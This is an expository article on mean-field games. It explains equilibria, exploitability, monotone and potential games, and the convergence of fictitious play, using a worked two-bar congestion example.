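# Fictitious Play and Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games, with and without Deep Reinforcement Learning

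## Games with infinitely many players and what counts as solving one

A mean-field game models a very large number of similar decision-makers, each of whom reacts to the crowd as a whole but is too small to change what it does. Typical cases are drivers picking a route, pedestrians crossing a station hall and households deciding how much to save. The model tracks only the distribution of players, meaning the fraction of them in each possible situation, and one representative player who faces that distribution. Solving the game means finding an equilibrium, a way of behaving that is best for each individual when everyone else behaves that way too.

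Researchers most often use two iterative methods for this purpose, fictitious play and online mirror descent. Fictitious play repeatedly computes the best reply to the average of all past crowd behaviour. Online mirror descent repeatedly scores the available actions under the current behaviour, adds each score to that action's running total, and shifts probability towards the actions with the highest totals. Researchers have also combined both methods with neural networks to try to handle games too large for direct calculation.

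### Why more players make the problem harder

In a game with finitely many players, the standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per player, such that nobody gains by changing only their own. Finding one is hard because each player's best policy depends on everyone else's, and the computation required grows quickly with the number of players. If 100 pedestrians share a grid of 100 cells, a pedestrian who reacts to where everybody is needs an instruction for each of the 100¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements of the crowd. Counting only how many people are in each cell, and ignoring who they are, still leaves more than 10⁵⁸ cases. *Bench-MFG* (Magnino, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a suite of test problems for mean-field games, gives this exponential growth as the reason standard multi-agent learning breaks down in large populations. *Scaling up Mean Field Games with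 Online Mirror Descent* (Perolat, Perrin and colleagues, 2021) points out that the famous successes of game-playing AI, in chess, Go, poker and StarCraft II, involved enormous numbers of positions but few players.

The mathematicians Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions got around the difficulty by going to the opposite extreme, a very large number of rational players. In *Mean field games* (Lasry and Lions, 2007), each player has limited information and chooses a strategy based on aggregate quantities. They took the name from statistical physics, where a particle responds to the average effect of all the others. Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines reached the same idea at about the same time and called it "Nash certainty equivalence".

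Letting the number of players go to infinity simplifies the problem in two ways. A single player has no effect on the crowd, so she can treat its behaviour as given. The law of large numbers also removes the randomness from the crowd. If infinitely many people each toss a coin, exactly half get heads. A player who knows where the crowd starts and what policy it uses can therefore work out its whole future, and she can choose her actions using only her own position and the time. Over 20 time steps, the pedestrian on the 100-cell grid needs 2,000 instructions, one for each cell at each step. Under suitable conditions, the resulting policy is also an approximate equilibrium of the game with many but finitely many players, which is the main practical reason for studying the limit.

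Economists had studied games with a continuum of players long before mean-field games were introduced. According to *Learning in Mean Field Games* (Laurière, Perrin and colleagues, 2022), mean-field games differ in that they never represent the continuum directly. They use only one player and one distribution, which avoids some delicate mathematics about uncountably many random variables.

### The model and its equations

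Lasry and Lions worked in continuous time, with a pair of differential equations. Work on learning algorithms usually uses a discrete-time version. The one below follows the textbook treatment in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026), with slightly simpler notation.

Time runs in steps $n = 0, 1, \dots, T$. At each step a player is in a state $x$, such as a cell of the grid, and takes an action $a$, such as a move north. Both come from finite sets. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi_n(a|x)$ of each action in each state at each time. The fraction of the population in state $x$ at time $n$ is $\mu_n(x)$, and the sequence $\mu = (\mu_0, \dots, \mu_T)$ is the population flow. The player receives a reward $r(x, a, \mu_n)$ and moves to state $x'$ with probability $P(x'|x, a, \mu_n)$, so the population can affect both her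 reward and her next state.

If everyone uses $\pi$, the crowd evolves from its starting distribution $\mu_0$ by the forward equation

$$\mu^{\pi}_{n+1}(x') = \sum_{x}\sum_{a} \mu^{\pi}_n(x)\,\pi_n(a|x)\,P(x'|x,a,\mu^{\pi}_n).$$

This is bookkeeping: the mass in a state tomorrow is the mass that flows into it today.

Now hold a flow $\mu$ fixed and ask how well one player does against it. Her expected total reward is

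$$J(\pi;\mu) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n=0}^{T} r(x_n,a_n,\mu_n)\Big].$$

With the flow fixed, she faces an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of one agent planning under uncertainty. The main tool for such problems is the Q-function $Q_n(x,a)$, the expected reward from time $n$ onwards for taking action $a$ in state $x$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The backward equation computes it from the last step to the first:

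$$Q_T(x,a) = r(x,a,\mu_T),$$

$$Q_n(x,a) = r(x,a,\mu_n) + \sum_{x'} P(x'|x,a,\mu_n)\Big[\sum_{b} Q_{n+1}(x',b)\,\pi_{n+1}(b|x')\Big].$$

Replacing the inner average over the next action $b$ with a maximum gives the optimal Q-function, and a policy that always picks an action with the highest optimal Q-value is a best response to $\mu$. Fictitious play needs this maximum and so has to solve the player's whole planning problem, while online mirror descent needs only the average, which evaluates the current policy.

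A mean-field equilibrium is a policy $\hat\pi$ that is a best response to the flow it generates, $\mu^{\hat\pi}$. The forward equation gives the flow, and the backward equation can be used to check that no player would gain by switching to another policy. Guo and Laurière prove that a game with finitely many states and actions has at least one equilibrium if its rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with the population distribution. Such a game may have several equilibria.

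Algorithms rarely hit an equilibrium exactly, so one also needs a measure of how far off a policy is. Exploitability is the most that a single player could gain by deviating while everyone else keeps to $\pi$:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi';\mu^{\pi}) - J(\pi;\mu^{\pi}).$$

Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero exactly at equilibrium. It measures how much a player could gain by deviating, not how far the policy is from equilibrium. Where payoffs are nearly flat, a policy can have low exploitability and still generate a flow quite unlike the equilibrium one. Exploitability is also in units of reward, so doubling every reward doubles it. An exploitability of 5 in one game and 50 in another cannot be compared without knowing the scale of rewards in each.

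The stationary version of the model has no final step. The player discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma < 1$ per step, and the policy does not depend on time. A single distribution that the policy leaves unchanged replaces the flow. Best response, equilibrium and exploitability are defined as before.

Two extensions recur in the literature. The first is common noise, which is randomness that affects all players at once, such as a storm that slows every driver. It makes the population flow random, so a player needs to know more than her own state and the time to choose well. The second is the multi-population game, which has several populations, such as predators and prey, each with its own distribution, rewards and policy. Each population's rewards can depend on all the distributions.

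### Two bars

For example, suppose everyone starts in the street and chooses between two bars. If a share $p$ of the crowd goes to bar A, each visitor there receives a reward of $1 - p$. The remaining $1 - p$ go to bar B, where each receives $0.6 - (1 - p)$. Both bars get worse as they fill up, and an empty bar A is better than an empty bar B. In the notation above, there are two time steps, the states are the street and the two bars, and the Q-values of the two actions in the street are the rewards at the two bars.

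| Share $p$ at bar A | Bar A pays | Bar B pays | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.4 | go to A | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | go to A | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | either | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | go to B | 0.6 |

At equilibrium both bars must give the same reward, or people would switch. Setting $1 - p = 0.6 - (1 - p)$ gives $p = 0.7$, where both rewards are 0.3. In the equilibrium policy, each person goes to bar A with probability 0.7. No policy that sends everybody to the same bar is an equilibrium, and finite mean-field games often have no equilibrium in which players act without randomising.

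The equilibrium also doesn't give the crowd the highest possible average payoff. At $p = 0.6$, the payoff is 0.4 at bar A and 0.2 at bar B, for an average of 0.32, but this split is not an equilibrium because visitors to bar B would rather be at bar A. Zero exploitability means that nobody wants to move, but everybody may still be worse off than necessary.

The obvious way to compute an equilibrium is fixed-point iteration, which starts from some flow, finds a best response to it, computes the new flow when the whole population adopts that response, and repeats. If the iteration converges, the result is an equilibrium, but here it does not converge. Suppose the crowd starts evenly split. Bar A has the higher payoff, so everyone goes there and $p$ becomes 1. Bar A's payoff is then 0 and bar B's would be 0.6, so everyone goes to bar B and $p$ becomes 0. An empty bar A offers a payoff of 1,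 so everyone goes back, and $p$ alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Averaging these two values does not give the equilibrium either, because their average is 0.5 and the equilibrium is 0.7.

One remedy is damping, which moves the crowd only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the best response each round. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the large swings disappear, but $p$ keeps moving between about 0.63 and 0.73 because the best response still flips completely each time $p$ crosses 0.7. A second remedy is to replace the best response with a softmax response, which chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\text{payoff}/\tau)$. A small "temperature" $\tau$ means a strong preference for the better action.

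Guo and Laurière work out what happens when one uses both remedies on a two-action congestion game of which the two bars are a special case. The iteration converges whenever

$$\alpha < \frac{2}{1 + 1/(2\tau)}.$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, the iteration converges for any $\alpha$ below one third, but not to the equilibrium. At the equilibrium, $p = 0.7$, the bars give equal payoffs, and a softmax over equal payoffs splits the crowd in half, so 0.7 cannot be a fixed point. The fixed point for $\tau = 0.1$ is about 0.666, with an exploitability of about 0.023. That may be good enough, but getting closer to 0.7 requires a lower temperature, which in turn requires smaller steps.

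### Contraction, monotonicity and potentials

Nearly all proofs that an algorithm finds an equilibrium assume one of three conditions on the structure of the game.

Contraction is the condition under which plain fixed-point iteration works. Suppose that every flow has a single best response, and write $\Gamma(\mu)$ for the flow that results when everyone adopts the best response to $\mu$. The game is contractive if there is a constant $\kappa < 1$ such that

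$$\|\Gamma(\mu) - \Gamma(\mu')\|_1 \le \kappa\,\|\mu - \mu'\|_1$$

for any two flows, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up absolute differences. Each round then shrinks the distance to equilibrium by at least the factor $\kappa$, and there is only one equilibrium to reach. The two-bar game fails the test badly: crowds with $p = 0.69$ and $p = 0.71$ are almost identical, yet one sends everybody to bar A and the other sends everybody to bar B. To make the game contractive, let bar A pay $3 - p$. It is now the better bar however full it gets, the response never changes, and the iteration is over after one round. The contractive test game of Magnino and colleagues is of the same kind. Players choose between staying put and switching places, and switching costs so much that everyone stays whatever the crowd does. Such games are easy precisely because the crowd has no influence on anyone's decision, and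 a theorem rules out more interesting contractive examples when states and actions are finite.

Monotonicity, which goes back to Lasry and Lions, concerns the direction in which the crowd affects rewards and not the size of the effect. In its simplest form it applies when the transition probabilities do not depend on the crowd and the reward splits into two parts, $r(x,a,\mu) = \bar r(x,a) + g(x,\mu)$. The game is monotone if, for any two population distributions,

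$$\sum_x \big(g(x,\mu) - g(x,\mu')\big)\big(\mu(x) - \mu'(x)\big) \le 0,$$

and strictly monotone if the sum is negative whenever the distributions differ. In words, states that gain people tend to lose appeal. Congestion is the standard example. For the two bars, comparing shares $p$ and $p'$ gives $-2(p - p')^2$, so the game is strictly monotone. Fixed-point iteration fails on it all the same.

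What strict monotonicity does guarantee is a unique equilibrium flow, and the argument is short. Suppose $\pi$ and $\pi'$ were equilibria with different flows. Each does at least as well as the other against its own flow, so

$$J(\pi;\mu^{\pi}) - J(\pi';\mu^{\pi}) + J(\pi';\mu^{\pi'}) - J(\pi;\mu^{\pi'}) \ge 0.$$

But summing the strict monotonicity inequality over time makes the same expression negative, which is a contradiction. Perolat and colleagues use this expression again in their convergence proof for online mirror descent.

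The requirement that transition probabilities not depend on the crowd excludes, for example, epidemic models in which the chance of catching a disease rises with the number of people who have it.

Reversing the sign of the crowd effect gives a herding game, which is not monotone. Let the reward be $p$ at bar A and $1 - p$ at bar B, so that people prefer the more crowded bar. The monotonicity sum is now $+2(p - p')^2$, and there are three equilibria: everyone at A, everyone at B, and an even split. Starting from $p = 0.6$, fixed-point iteration sends everyone to bar A, where they stay. Losing monotonicity therefore need not make an equilibrium hard to find, but which equilibrium is found can depend on the starting point. Guo and Laurière show that for softmax responses at low temperature (below 0.5 in this game), no amount of damping makes the iteration converge to the even split from nearby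 starting points.

A potential game is one in which a single function summarises everyone's incentives. Keep the assumptions about transitions and rewards from the monotone case. The game has a potential if there is a differentiable function $F$ of the population distribution with

$$g(x,\mu) = \frac{\partial F}{\partial \mu(x)}(\mu).$$

People who move to a state with a higher payoff then increase $F$, so finding an equilibrium becomes something like ordinary optimisation. For the two bars, $F$ can be $p - p^2/2 + 0.6q - q^2/2$, where $q = 1 - p$ is the share at bar B. Substituting for $q$ gives $0.1 + 1.4p - p^2$, which peaks at $p = 0.7$. The herding game also has a potential, $(p^2 + q^2)/2$, with peaks at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ and its minimum at the even split. All three points are equilibria, but moving uphill leads only to the two peaks.

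Rock-paper-scissors has no potential. In the crowd version, each player picks one of the three, and the payoff is the share of the population that the choice beats minus the share that beats it. If the whole crowd moves gradually from rock to paper, paper's payoff is exactly 1 higher than rock's throughout, so a potential would have to rise by 1. It would have to rise by another 1 from paper to scissors, and by another 1 from scissors back to rock. The crowd would then be back where it began, but with a potential 3 higher, which is impossible. Magnino and colleagues reach the same conclusion by checking a symmetry condition on the derivatives of the payoffs, and they warn that such cyclic interactions can make learning algorithms cycle.

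The monotonicity sum for rock-paper-scissors is zero for every pair of distributions, so the game is monotone but not strictly monotone. It has no potential, which shows that a monotone game need not have one. The converse also fails, because herding has a potential but is not monotone.

### Learning from samples

Everything so far has assumed exact computation, in which one knows the transition probabilities and rewards and can sum over every state. For large games the sums become too long, and in some applications nobody knows the probabilities. Reinforcement learning replaces the sums by experience. A learner acts, observes the reward $r$ and the next state $x'$, and uses the observation to improve an estimate of the Q-function. The classic method, Q-learning, corrects the estimate a little after each transition:

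$$Q_n(x,a) \leftarrow Q_n(x,a) + \eta\,\Big[r + \max_{a'} Q_{n+1}(x',a') - Q_n(x,a)\Big].$$

The term in brackets is the gap between the current estimate and what the learner has just seen, and the step size $\eta$ controls how much of the gap to close. The estimates approach the optimal Q-function if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink suitably. If we replace the maximum with an average over the actions of a given policy, the estimates approach that policy's Q-function instead.

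A table of Q-values is impractical when there are millions of states. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes a state as input and returns an estimated value for each action. The network can generalise to states the learner has never visited. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the square of the bracketed gap. To keep training reasonably stable, the learner draws its examples at random from a "replay buffer" of past transitions and computes the target values with a "target network", an older copy of the network that it updates only occasionally. The guarantees for tables do not carry over to neural networks in general.

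In a mean-field game the rewards and transitions depend on the population, so the simulation has to supply the population flow while the player learns. Laurière and colleagues explain that in the basic setting, without common noise, the player doesn't need to observe the flow itself, only rewards and transitions that reflect it. In small finite games the environment can compute the flow exactly from the forward equation, as OpenSpiel, an open-source library of games and algorithms, does. Experiments of this kind learn the Q-function from samples but still use the known model to update the population. The alternative is to simulate a large finite population and count the players in each state, which introduces another error.

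Sampling also affects the measurement of success. Exploitability contains a maximum over all policies. When a game is too large to compute this maximum exactly, the best one can do is train a deviating player and measure how much she gains. If she does not learn a true best response, the measured exploitability is too low.

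## Fictitious play: the algorithm and its convergence proofs

Moving the two-bar crowd a tenth of the way towards the best response each round ends the large swings, but the crowd keeps circling the equilibrium because the step never gets smaller. Fictitious play shrinks the step, so the crowd moves half of the way, then a third, then a quarter. With these fractions, its position is always the plain average of all the flows so far, and each new best response moves that average less than the last.

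George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951 for ordinary two-player games, half a century before mean-field games were introduced. It simulates repeated play in which each player always picks the best reply to the mix of actions the opponent has used so far. In the same year Julia Robinson proved that these mixes approach an equilibrium in zero-sum games, where one player wins what the other loses. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley showed that the method can fail in other games, using an example with three actions per player in which play cycles forever. Dov Monderer and Shapley later proved convergence for potential games.

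Pierre Cardaliaguet and Saeed Hadikhanloo brought the method to mean-field games in *Learning in Mean Field Games: the Fictitious Play* (2015). They had in mind commuters who forecast traffic from what they have seen and revise the forecast when it proves wrong. For potential games in continuous time and space, they proved that every limit point of fictitious play is an equilibrium. If the game is also monotone, so that there is only one equilibrium, the whole sequence converges to it. In *Finite mean field games* (2018), Hadikhanloo and Silva proved convergence for games with finitely many states and time steps. They did not need a potential, but they assumed that the game is monotone and that every flow has a single best response.

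### The algorithm

Start with any policy $\pi^1$ and let $\bar\mu^1$ be the flow it generates. Then, for $k = 1, 2, \dots$:

1. Compute a best response $\pi^{k+1}$ to the average flow $\bar\mu^k$, using the backward equation with a maximum.
2. Compute the flow $\mu^{k+1}$ that results when everyone uses $\pi^{k+1}$, using the forward equation.
3. Update the average:

$$\bar\mu^{k+1} = \frac{k}{k+1}\,\bar\mu^k + \frac{1}{k+1}\,\mu^{k+1}.$$

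Fixed-point iteration uses only the first two steps, so the averaging adds almost no computation. Each round takes one backward and one forward sweep through time.

The algorithm outputs an average flow, but a player needs a policy. To reproduce the average flow, the policy must average the action probabilities in each state across rounds, weighting each round by the share of the crowd in that state. Suppose that in one round 90% of the crowd is in the east hall of a station at noon and everyone there turns left, while in another round only 10% is there and everyone turns right. On average, half of the crowd is in the hall, and 90% of them turn left. An unweighted average of the two policies would make them turn left and right equally often, which would produce a different flow.

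The correct average weights each policy by how many people it brought to the state. If $\mu^i$ is the flow of $\pi^i$, then

$$\bar\pi^{k}_n(a|x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mu^i_n(x)\,\pi^i_n(a|x)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mu^i_n(x)}.$$

In the station example, this gives a probability of $(0.9 \cdot 1 + 0.1 \cdot 0)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9$ for turning left. In a state that no past policy reached, the denominator is zero and the policy can take any action.

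Perrin, Perolat and colleagues (2020), in *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games*, prove that this policy generates exactly the average flow. By the formula, $\bar\mu^k_n(x)\,\bar\pi^k_n(a|x)$ is the average number of people who were in state $x$ and took action $a$. Averaging the forward equation over rounds therefore gives

$$\bar\mu^k_{n+1}(x') = \sum_x\sum_a P(x'|x,a)\,\bar\mu^k_n(x)\,\bar\pi^k_n(a|x),$$

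which is the forward equation for $\bar\pi^k$. The step works because $P$ is the same in every round. In an epidemic model, where the crowd affects the chance of infection, each round has its own transition probabilities and the argument breaks down. Guo and Laurière warn that the recovered policy then need not reproduce the average flow, and they treat the flow as the algorithm's main output. The policy becomes reliable only once the iterates are close to equilibrium.

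The crowd can also realise the average without the formula if each person draws one of the past policies at random before the game starts and sticks to it throughout. The crowd then follows the average flow, again provided that transitions do not depend on the crowd.

### The two bars again

In the two-bar game, suppose that everyone starts at bar A, so that the first average is $p = 1$.

| Round | Average share at bar A | Best response | Exploitability of the average |
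|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | go to B | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | go to A | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.667 | go to A | 0.022 |
| 4 | 0.75 | go to B | 0.075 |
| 5 | 0.6 | go to A | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.667 | go to A | 0.022 |
| 7 | 0.714 | go to B | 0.020 |

The average approaches 0.7, but exploitability does not fall steadily. It rises between the third and fifth rounds, when the average overshoots 0.7, first upwards and then downwards. In the tenth round the average is exactly 0.7, so both bars are best responses. If the algorithm breaks the tie by sending everyone to one bar, the average then moves to 0.727 or 0.636. Later overshoots are smaller because round $k$ moves the average by less than $1/k$, and exploitability shrinks roughly in proportion.

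Every best response in the table sends the whole crowd to one bar, yet the average of these responses approaches an equilibrium in which people randomise. *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games with Optimal Stopping* (Luo, Shen et al., 2026) uses the same effect in games where players decide only when to leave. A player prefers to stay if everyone else is leaving, since the place will empty, and to leave if everyone else is staying, so these games may have no equilibrium without randomisation. Luo and colleagues solve only the simpler problem of a player who leaves or stays with certainty, then average the solutions to get the exit probabilities.

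### Why it converges in monotone games

Perrin and colleagues study an idealised version in which the rounds blur into a continuous time $t$. This is the time over which players learn, separate from the steps $n$ of the game itself. Write $\bar\mu^t$ for the average flow at time $t$, $\bar\pi^t$ for the policy that generates it, and $b^t$ for the flow of a best response to $\bar\mu^t$. From $t = 1$ onwards, the average moves towards the best response at a speed that falls as $1/t$:

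$$\frac{d}{dt}\bar\mu^t_n(x) = \frac{1}{t}\big(b^t_n(x) - \bar\mu^t_n(x)\big).$$

They assume that the game is monotone in the sense of Lasry and Lions, so the reward splits into $\bar r(x,a) + g(x,\mu)$ and the transitions do not depend on the crowd. The quantity to follow is the exploitability of the average policy,

$$\phi(t) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi';\bar\mu^t) - J(\bar\pi^t;\bar\mu^t).$$

As the average flow moves, the rewards change, which affects both terms. In the first term the best response may change too, but a small adjustment to a policy that is already optimal makes no difference to first order. So the first term changes at the rate

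$$\sum_n\sum_x b^t_n(x)\,\frac{d}{dt}g(x,\bar\mu^t_n).$$

The second term changes for two reasons. The average policy meets the same change in rewards, which contributes the same sum with $\bar\mu^t_n(x)$ in place of $b^t_n(x)$. The average policy also shifts towards the best response at speed $1/t$. Its reward is linear in the numbers of people in each state taking each action, so the shift closes the gap in reward at the rate $\phi(t)/t$. Subtracting the second term's change from the first gives

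$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = -\frac{\phi(t)}{t} + \sum_n\sum_x \big(b^t_n(x) - \bar\mu^t_n(x)\big)\frac{d}{dt}g(x,\bar\mu^t_n).$$

By the equation of motion, $b^t_n - \bar\mu^t_n$ equals $t$ times the velocity of the average flow. The last sum is therefore

$$t\sum_n\sum_x \frac{d\bar\mu^t_n(x)}{dt}\,\frac{d}{dt}g(x,\bar\mu^t_n),$$

and this is the only place where monotonicity comes in. Applying the Lasry–Lions inequality to the average flow at two nearby times, and letting the times approach each other, shows that the sum cannot be positive. States that are filling up are losing appeal. Hence

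$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} \le -\frac{\phi(t)}{t}.$$

It follows that $t\,\phi(t)$ never increases, so $\phi(t) \le \phi(1)/t$. In the usual notation, exploitability is $O(1/t)$.

The starting exploitability is the only constant in the bound that can grow with the number of states or actions. The bound is also the best possible for this class of games. In the crowd version of rock-paper-scissors, the monotonicity sum is always zero, so the inequality becomes an equality and exploitability is exactly $\phi(1)/t$. In a herding game, the extra term has the opposite sign, so the argument gives no bound.

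The proof extends to common noise with little change. Policies and flows depend on the shocks so far, and fictitious play keeps a separate average for each possible history of shocks. The calculation holds within each history, and weighting the histories by their probabilities gives the same inequality and $O(1/t)$ rate. Perrin and colleagues present this as the first convergence result for a learning method in mean-field games with common noise.

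The drawback is that the number of histories can be very large. One coin flip at each of 30 steps gives more than a billion. Two of the games that Perrin and colleagues tested have far fewer. In both, people on a beach want to be near a bar but away from the crowd. In one version, the bar closes halfway through with probability one half, so only two histories matter, and people start to drift away from the bar before the possible closing time. In the other, the bar can close at any step in the first half and never reopens, which gives 16 histories over 30 steps.

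The same argument also covers infinite-horizon games with discounted rewards. In these games, rewards depend on the crowd through its discounted visit counts, where a visit $n$ steps into the game has weight $\gamma^n$. In the stationary model described earlier, rewards instead depend on a distribution that the policy leaves unchanged.

### Potential games and the Frank–Wolfe method

Games with a potential allow a different proof, because in them fictitious play coincides with the optimisation method that Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956. The method maximises a concave function over a convex set. Each step finds the point in the set that maximises the function's linear approximation at the current point, then moves a fraction of the way there.

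To see the connection, describe the crowd by $d_n(x,a)$, the fraction of people who are in state $x$ at time $n$ and take action $a$. If the transitions do not depend on the crowd, the possible values of $d$ form a convex set. The potential of the whole game is

$$\mathcal{F}(d) = \sum_n\Big[\sum_{x}\sum_{a} \bar r(x,a)\,d_n(x,a) + F(\mu_n)\Big],$$

and its derivative with respect to $d_n(x,a)$ is $\bar r(x,a) + g(x,\mu_n)$, the reward that a player in state $x$ receives for action $a$. Maximising the linear approximation therefore means maximising one player's reward against the current flow, which is the best-response problem. Moving a fraction $1/(k+1)$ of the way towards the solution is the averaging step.

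Exploitability is the largest increase in $\mathcal{F}$ under its linear approximation, which optimisers call the Frank–Wolfe gap. For the two bars, where the potential is $0.59 - (p-0.7)^2$, the slope at $p = 0.5$ is 0.4. Moving everyone to bar A would raise $p$ by 0.5, so the linear approximation gives an increase of 0.2, which is the exploitability in the table. The largest possible increase in the potential itself is only 0.04, because the function curves downwards.

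A concave function always lies below its linear approximation, so the shortfall $h_k$ between the current potential and its maximum is never larger than the exploitability $\phi_k$. One round then gives

$$h_{k+1} \le h_k - \frac{\phi_k}{k+1} + \frac{C}{(k+1)^2} \le \frac{k}{k+1}\,h_k + \frac{C}{(k+1)^2},$$

where the constant $C$ allows for the curvature of $\mathcal{F}$. Multiplying by $k+1$ and adding up the rounds gives $h_k = O(\ln k / k)$. This calculation applies to the actual rounds of the algorithm, and it does not need best responses to be unique, so it covers the two-bar game.

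Matthieu Geist and colleagues made the connection for a class of discrete potential games. Lavigne and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Generalized conditional gradient and learning in potential mean field games*, established it in continuous time and space, for games in which players interact through their density and through a price that depends on everyone's actions. Their version linearises only the part of the potential that concerns the crowd and leaves each player's own cost of moving unchanged. An earlier work with the same title (2021) had obtained $O(\ln k/k)$ for the potential and $O(\sqrt{\ln k/k})$ for exploitability, with steps of $1/(k+1)$. Lavigne and Pfeiffer improve on this by showing that steps of $c/(k+c)$, for any positive $c$, give a shortfall in potential of $O(k^{-c})$. Ordinary fictitious play is the case $c = 1$, and $c = 2$ gives $1/k^2$. If each step is instead chosen to improve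 the potential as much as possible, the shortfall shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. This option suits computation when the potential can be evaluated, but it is hard to interpret as players learning from experience.

These faster rates require the best response to be unique and to change gradually as the crowd does. Lavigne and Pfeiffer's model ensures this with a strictly convex cost of moving and random noise that smooths the flow. In the two-bar example, the best response flips from one bar to the other, so steps of $c/(k+c)$ keep overshooting 0.7 by an amount of order $1/k$, and a larger $c$ makes the overshoot worse. The shortfall $(p-0.7)^2$ therefore cannot fall faster than about $1/k^2$, whatever $c$ is. *High-dimensional Mean-Field Games by Particle-based Flow Matching* (2025) reports that later work extended the $k^{-c}$ rate to games without a potential, where the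 best step size depends on the curvature of the players' cost of moving.

Without concavity, the potential can still be used to prove convergence, but the result is weaker. Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo work with costs, so their potential should go down. They show that in round $k$ it falls by an amount proportional to $a_k/k$, up to an error of order $1/k^2$, where $a_k$ measures how far the best response is from the current average. The errors have a finite sum and the potential is bounded below, so the sum of all the $a_k/k$ is also finite. Since the sum of $1/k$ is infinite, $a_k$ cannot stay above any positive level. They also show that $a_k$ changes little from one round to the next, which forces it to zero. This argument does not determine which equilibrium the crowd approaches. In the herding game, a start at $p = 0.6$ gives averages of 0.6, 0.8, 0.867 and so on towards 1, and a start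 at 0.4 leads to 0.

The same reasoning allows other step sizes, and Luo and colleagues accept any whose sum is infinite and whose squares have a finite sum. The first condition lets the average move any distance, and the second bounds the total error from overshooting. A constant step of 0.1 violates the second condition, which is why damping alone leaves the two-bar crowd circling. In one of their numerical tests, a two-dimensional game with no equilibrium in pure strategies, the algorithm failed to converge when the step sizes did not meet these conditions.

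### Averaging what players do

In Meynard's (2026) *Learning Controls in Mean Field Games*, players observe the velocity each person chooses along the way and average those velocities person by person, whereas in the versions above they observe and average the crowd's distribution. Suppose the best response is to walk left in one round and right in the next. Averaging the distributions produces a crowd in which half the people walk left and half walk right, while averaging the velocities produces a crowd that stands still.

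Meynard assumes that costs are convex in a player's position and velocity, because standing still is only sensible if intermediate choices are no worse than the extremes. The method therefore does not carry over to the two bars, since there is no bar in between. It does handle potential games in which a player's cost depends on other players' actions as well as their positions, even when the two effects are not separable. For example, traders may care how fast everyone else is selling. The potential need not be convex in the distribution, and the game need not be monotone.

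Meynard proves that if the step sizes meet the two conditions above, the distance between the latest best response and the average goes to zero. If the potential is also convex in the players' choices, both converge to the unique equilibrium. Under common noise, Meynard proves only that the sequence has limit points and that each is an equilibrium in a generalised sense, which allows for extra randomness in the crowd's behaviour. This is still the first convergence result for fictitious play with common noise outside monotone games. Meynard gives no convergence rates for any of these results.

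### Best responses that are only nearly best

All these proofs assume that players find an exact best response in every round. A player who learns from samples will not. Elie, Pérolat and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence of Model Free Learning in Mean Field Games*, ask how the errors build up when any single-agent learning method supplies the responses. If the learner returns $\hat\pi^{k+1}$ in place of the best response to $\bar\mu^k$, the error of the round is the reward it gives up,

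$$\ell_k = \max_{\pi'}J(\pi';\bar\mu^k) - J(\hat\pi^{k+1};\bar\mu^k).$$

For monotone games in which players choose their own movement and face no noise, Elie and colleagues bound the exploitability of the final average in terms of the accumulated errors.

The continuous-time calculation shows the mechanism more simply. With an imperfect response, the average policy's reward catches up at the rate $(\phi - \ell)/t$ instead of $\phi/t$. The average flow also moves towards the wrong target, so the monotonicity argument leaves a remainder proportional to $\Delta(t)$, the distance between the flow of the learned response and the flow of the true one. Together these give

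$$\phi(t) \le \frac{\phi(1)}{t} + \frac{1}{t}\int_1^t \big(\ell(s) + c\,\Delta(s)\big)\,ds,$$

where $c$ depends on how sharply rewards react to the crowd. The errors enter as an average over time and do not pile up as a sum. Bad responses early on fade away, and if the errors shrink to zero then so does exploitability. If they settle at a positive level, the bound does too, and running more rounds will not bring it down.

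The term in $\Delta$ is difficult because an almost optimal response can still generate a very different flow from the optimal one. At $p = 0.69$, the reward at bar A is only 0.02 higher than at bar B. A learner who sends everyone to B loses only 0.02, but moves the whole crowd to the wrong bar. Elie and colleagues assume that a player's reward is strictly curved in the action, and in such games near-best actions tend to lie close to the best one.

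Exploitability is an average over the population, so even when it is small, a few players might still gain a lot by deviating. But if it is at most $\varepsilon^2$, then at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of players can gain no more than $\varepsilon$ each. For instance, with an exploitability of 0.01, at least 90% of players are within 0.1 of the best they could do.

Another way to save computation is to update the policy and the population together in each iteration, instead of solving the planning problem every time. *Provable Fictitious Play for General Mean-Field Games* (2020) does this for stationary games.

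### The last best response and the size of the steps

The guarantee for monotone games applies to the average, not to the latest best response. In the two-bar example, each best response sends everyone to a single bar, so its exploitability as a policy for the whole crowd is always either 0.6 or 1.4, however long the algorithm runs. The last best response does converge if best responses are unique and vary continuously with the flow, as in the theorem of Hadikhanloo and Silva. In their example, a player incurs a penalty of $\varepsilon \log q$ for choosing an option with probability $q$, which turns the best response into a softmax. This penalty also changes the game's equilibrium. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two-bar equilibrium moves from 0.7 to about 0.666, the point that the softmax iteration also reached.

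Someone who wants to use the equilibrium policy therefore needs the average. The average is easy to compute with a table, since one only has to keep running totals of how many people took each action in each state. It is much harder to compute when each best response is a neural network.

The $O(1/t)$ theorem also does not automatically carry over from continuous time to discrete rounds. In continuous time, the two-bar crowd that starts at $p = 1$ moves down along $p = 1/t$, reaches 0.7 at $t \approx 1.43$ and stays there. The discrete algorithm jumps from 1 to 0.5 in a single round, then keeps overshooting 0.7 in smaller and smaller steps.

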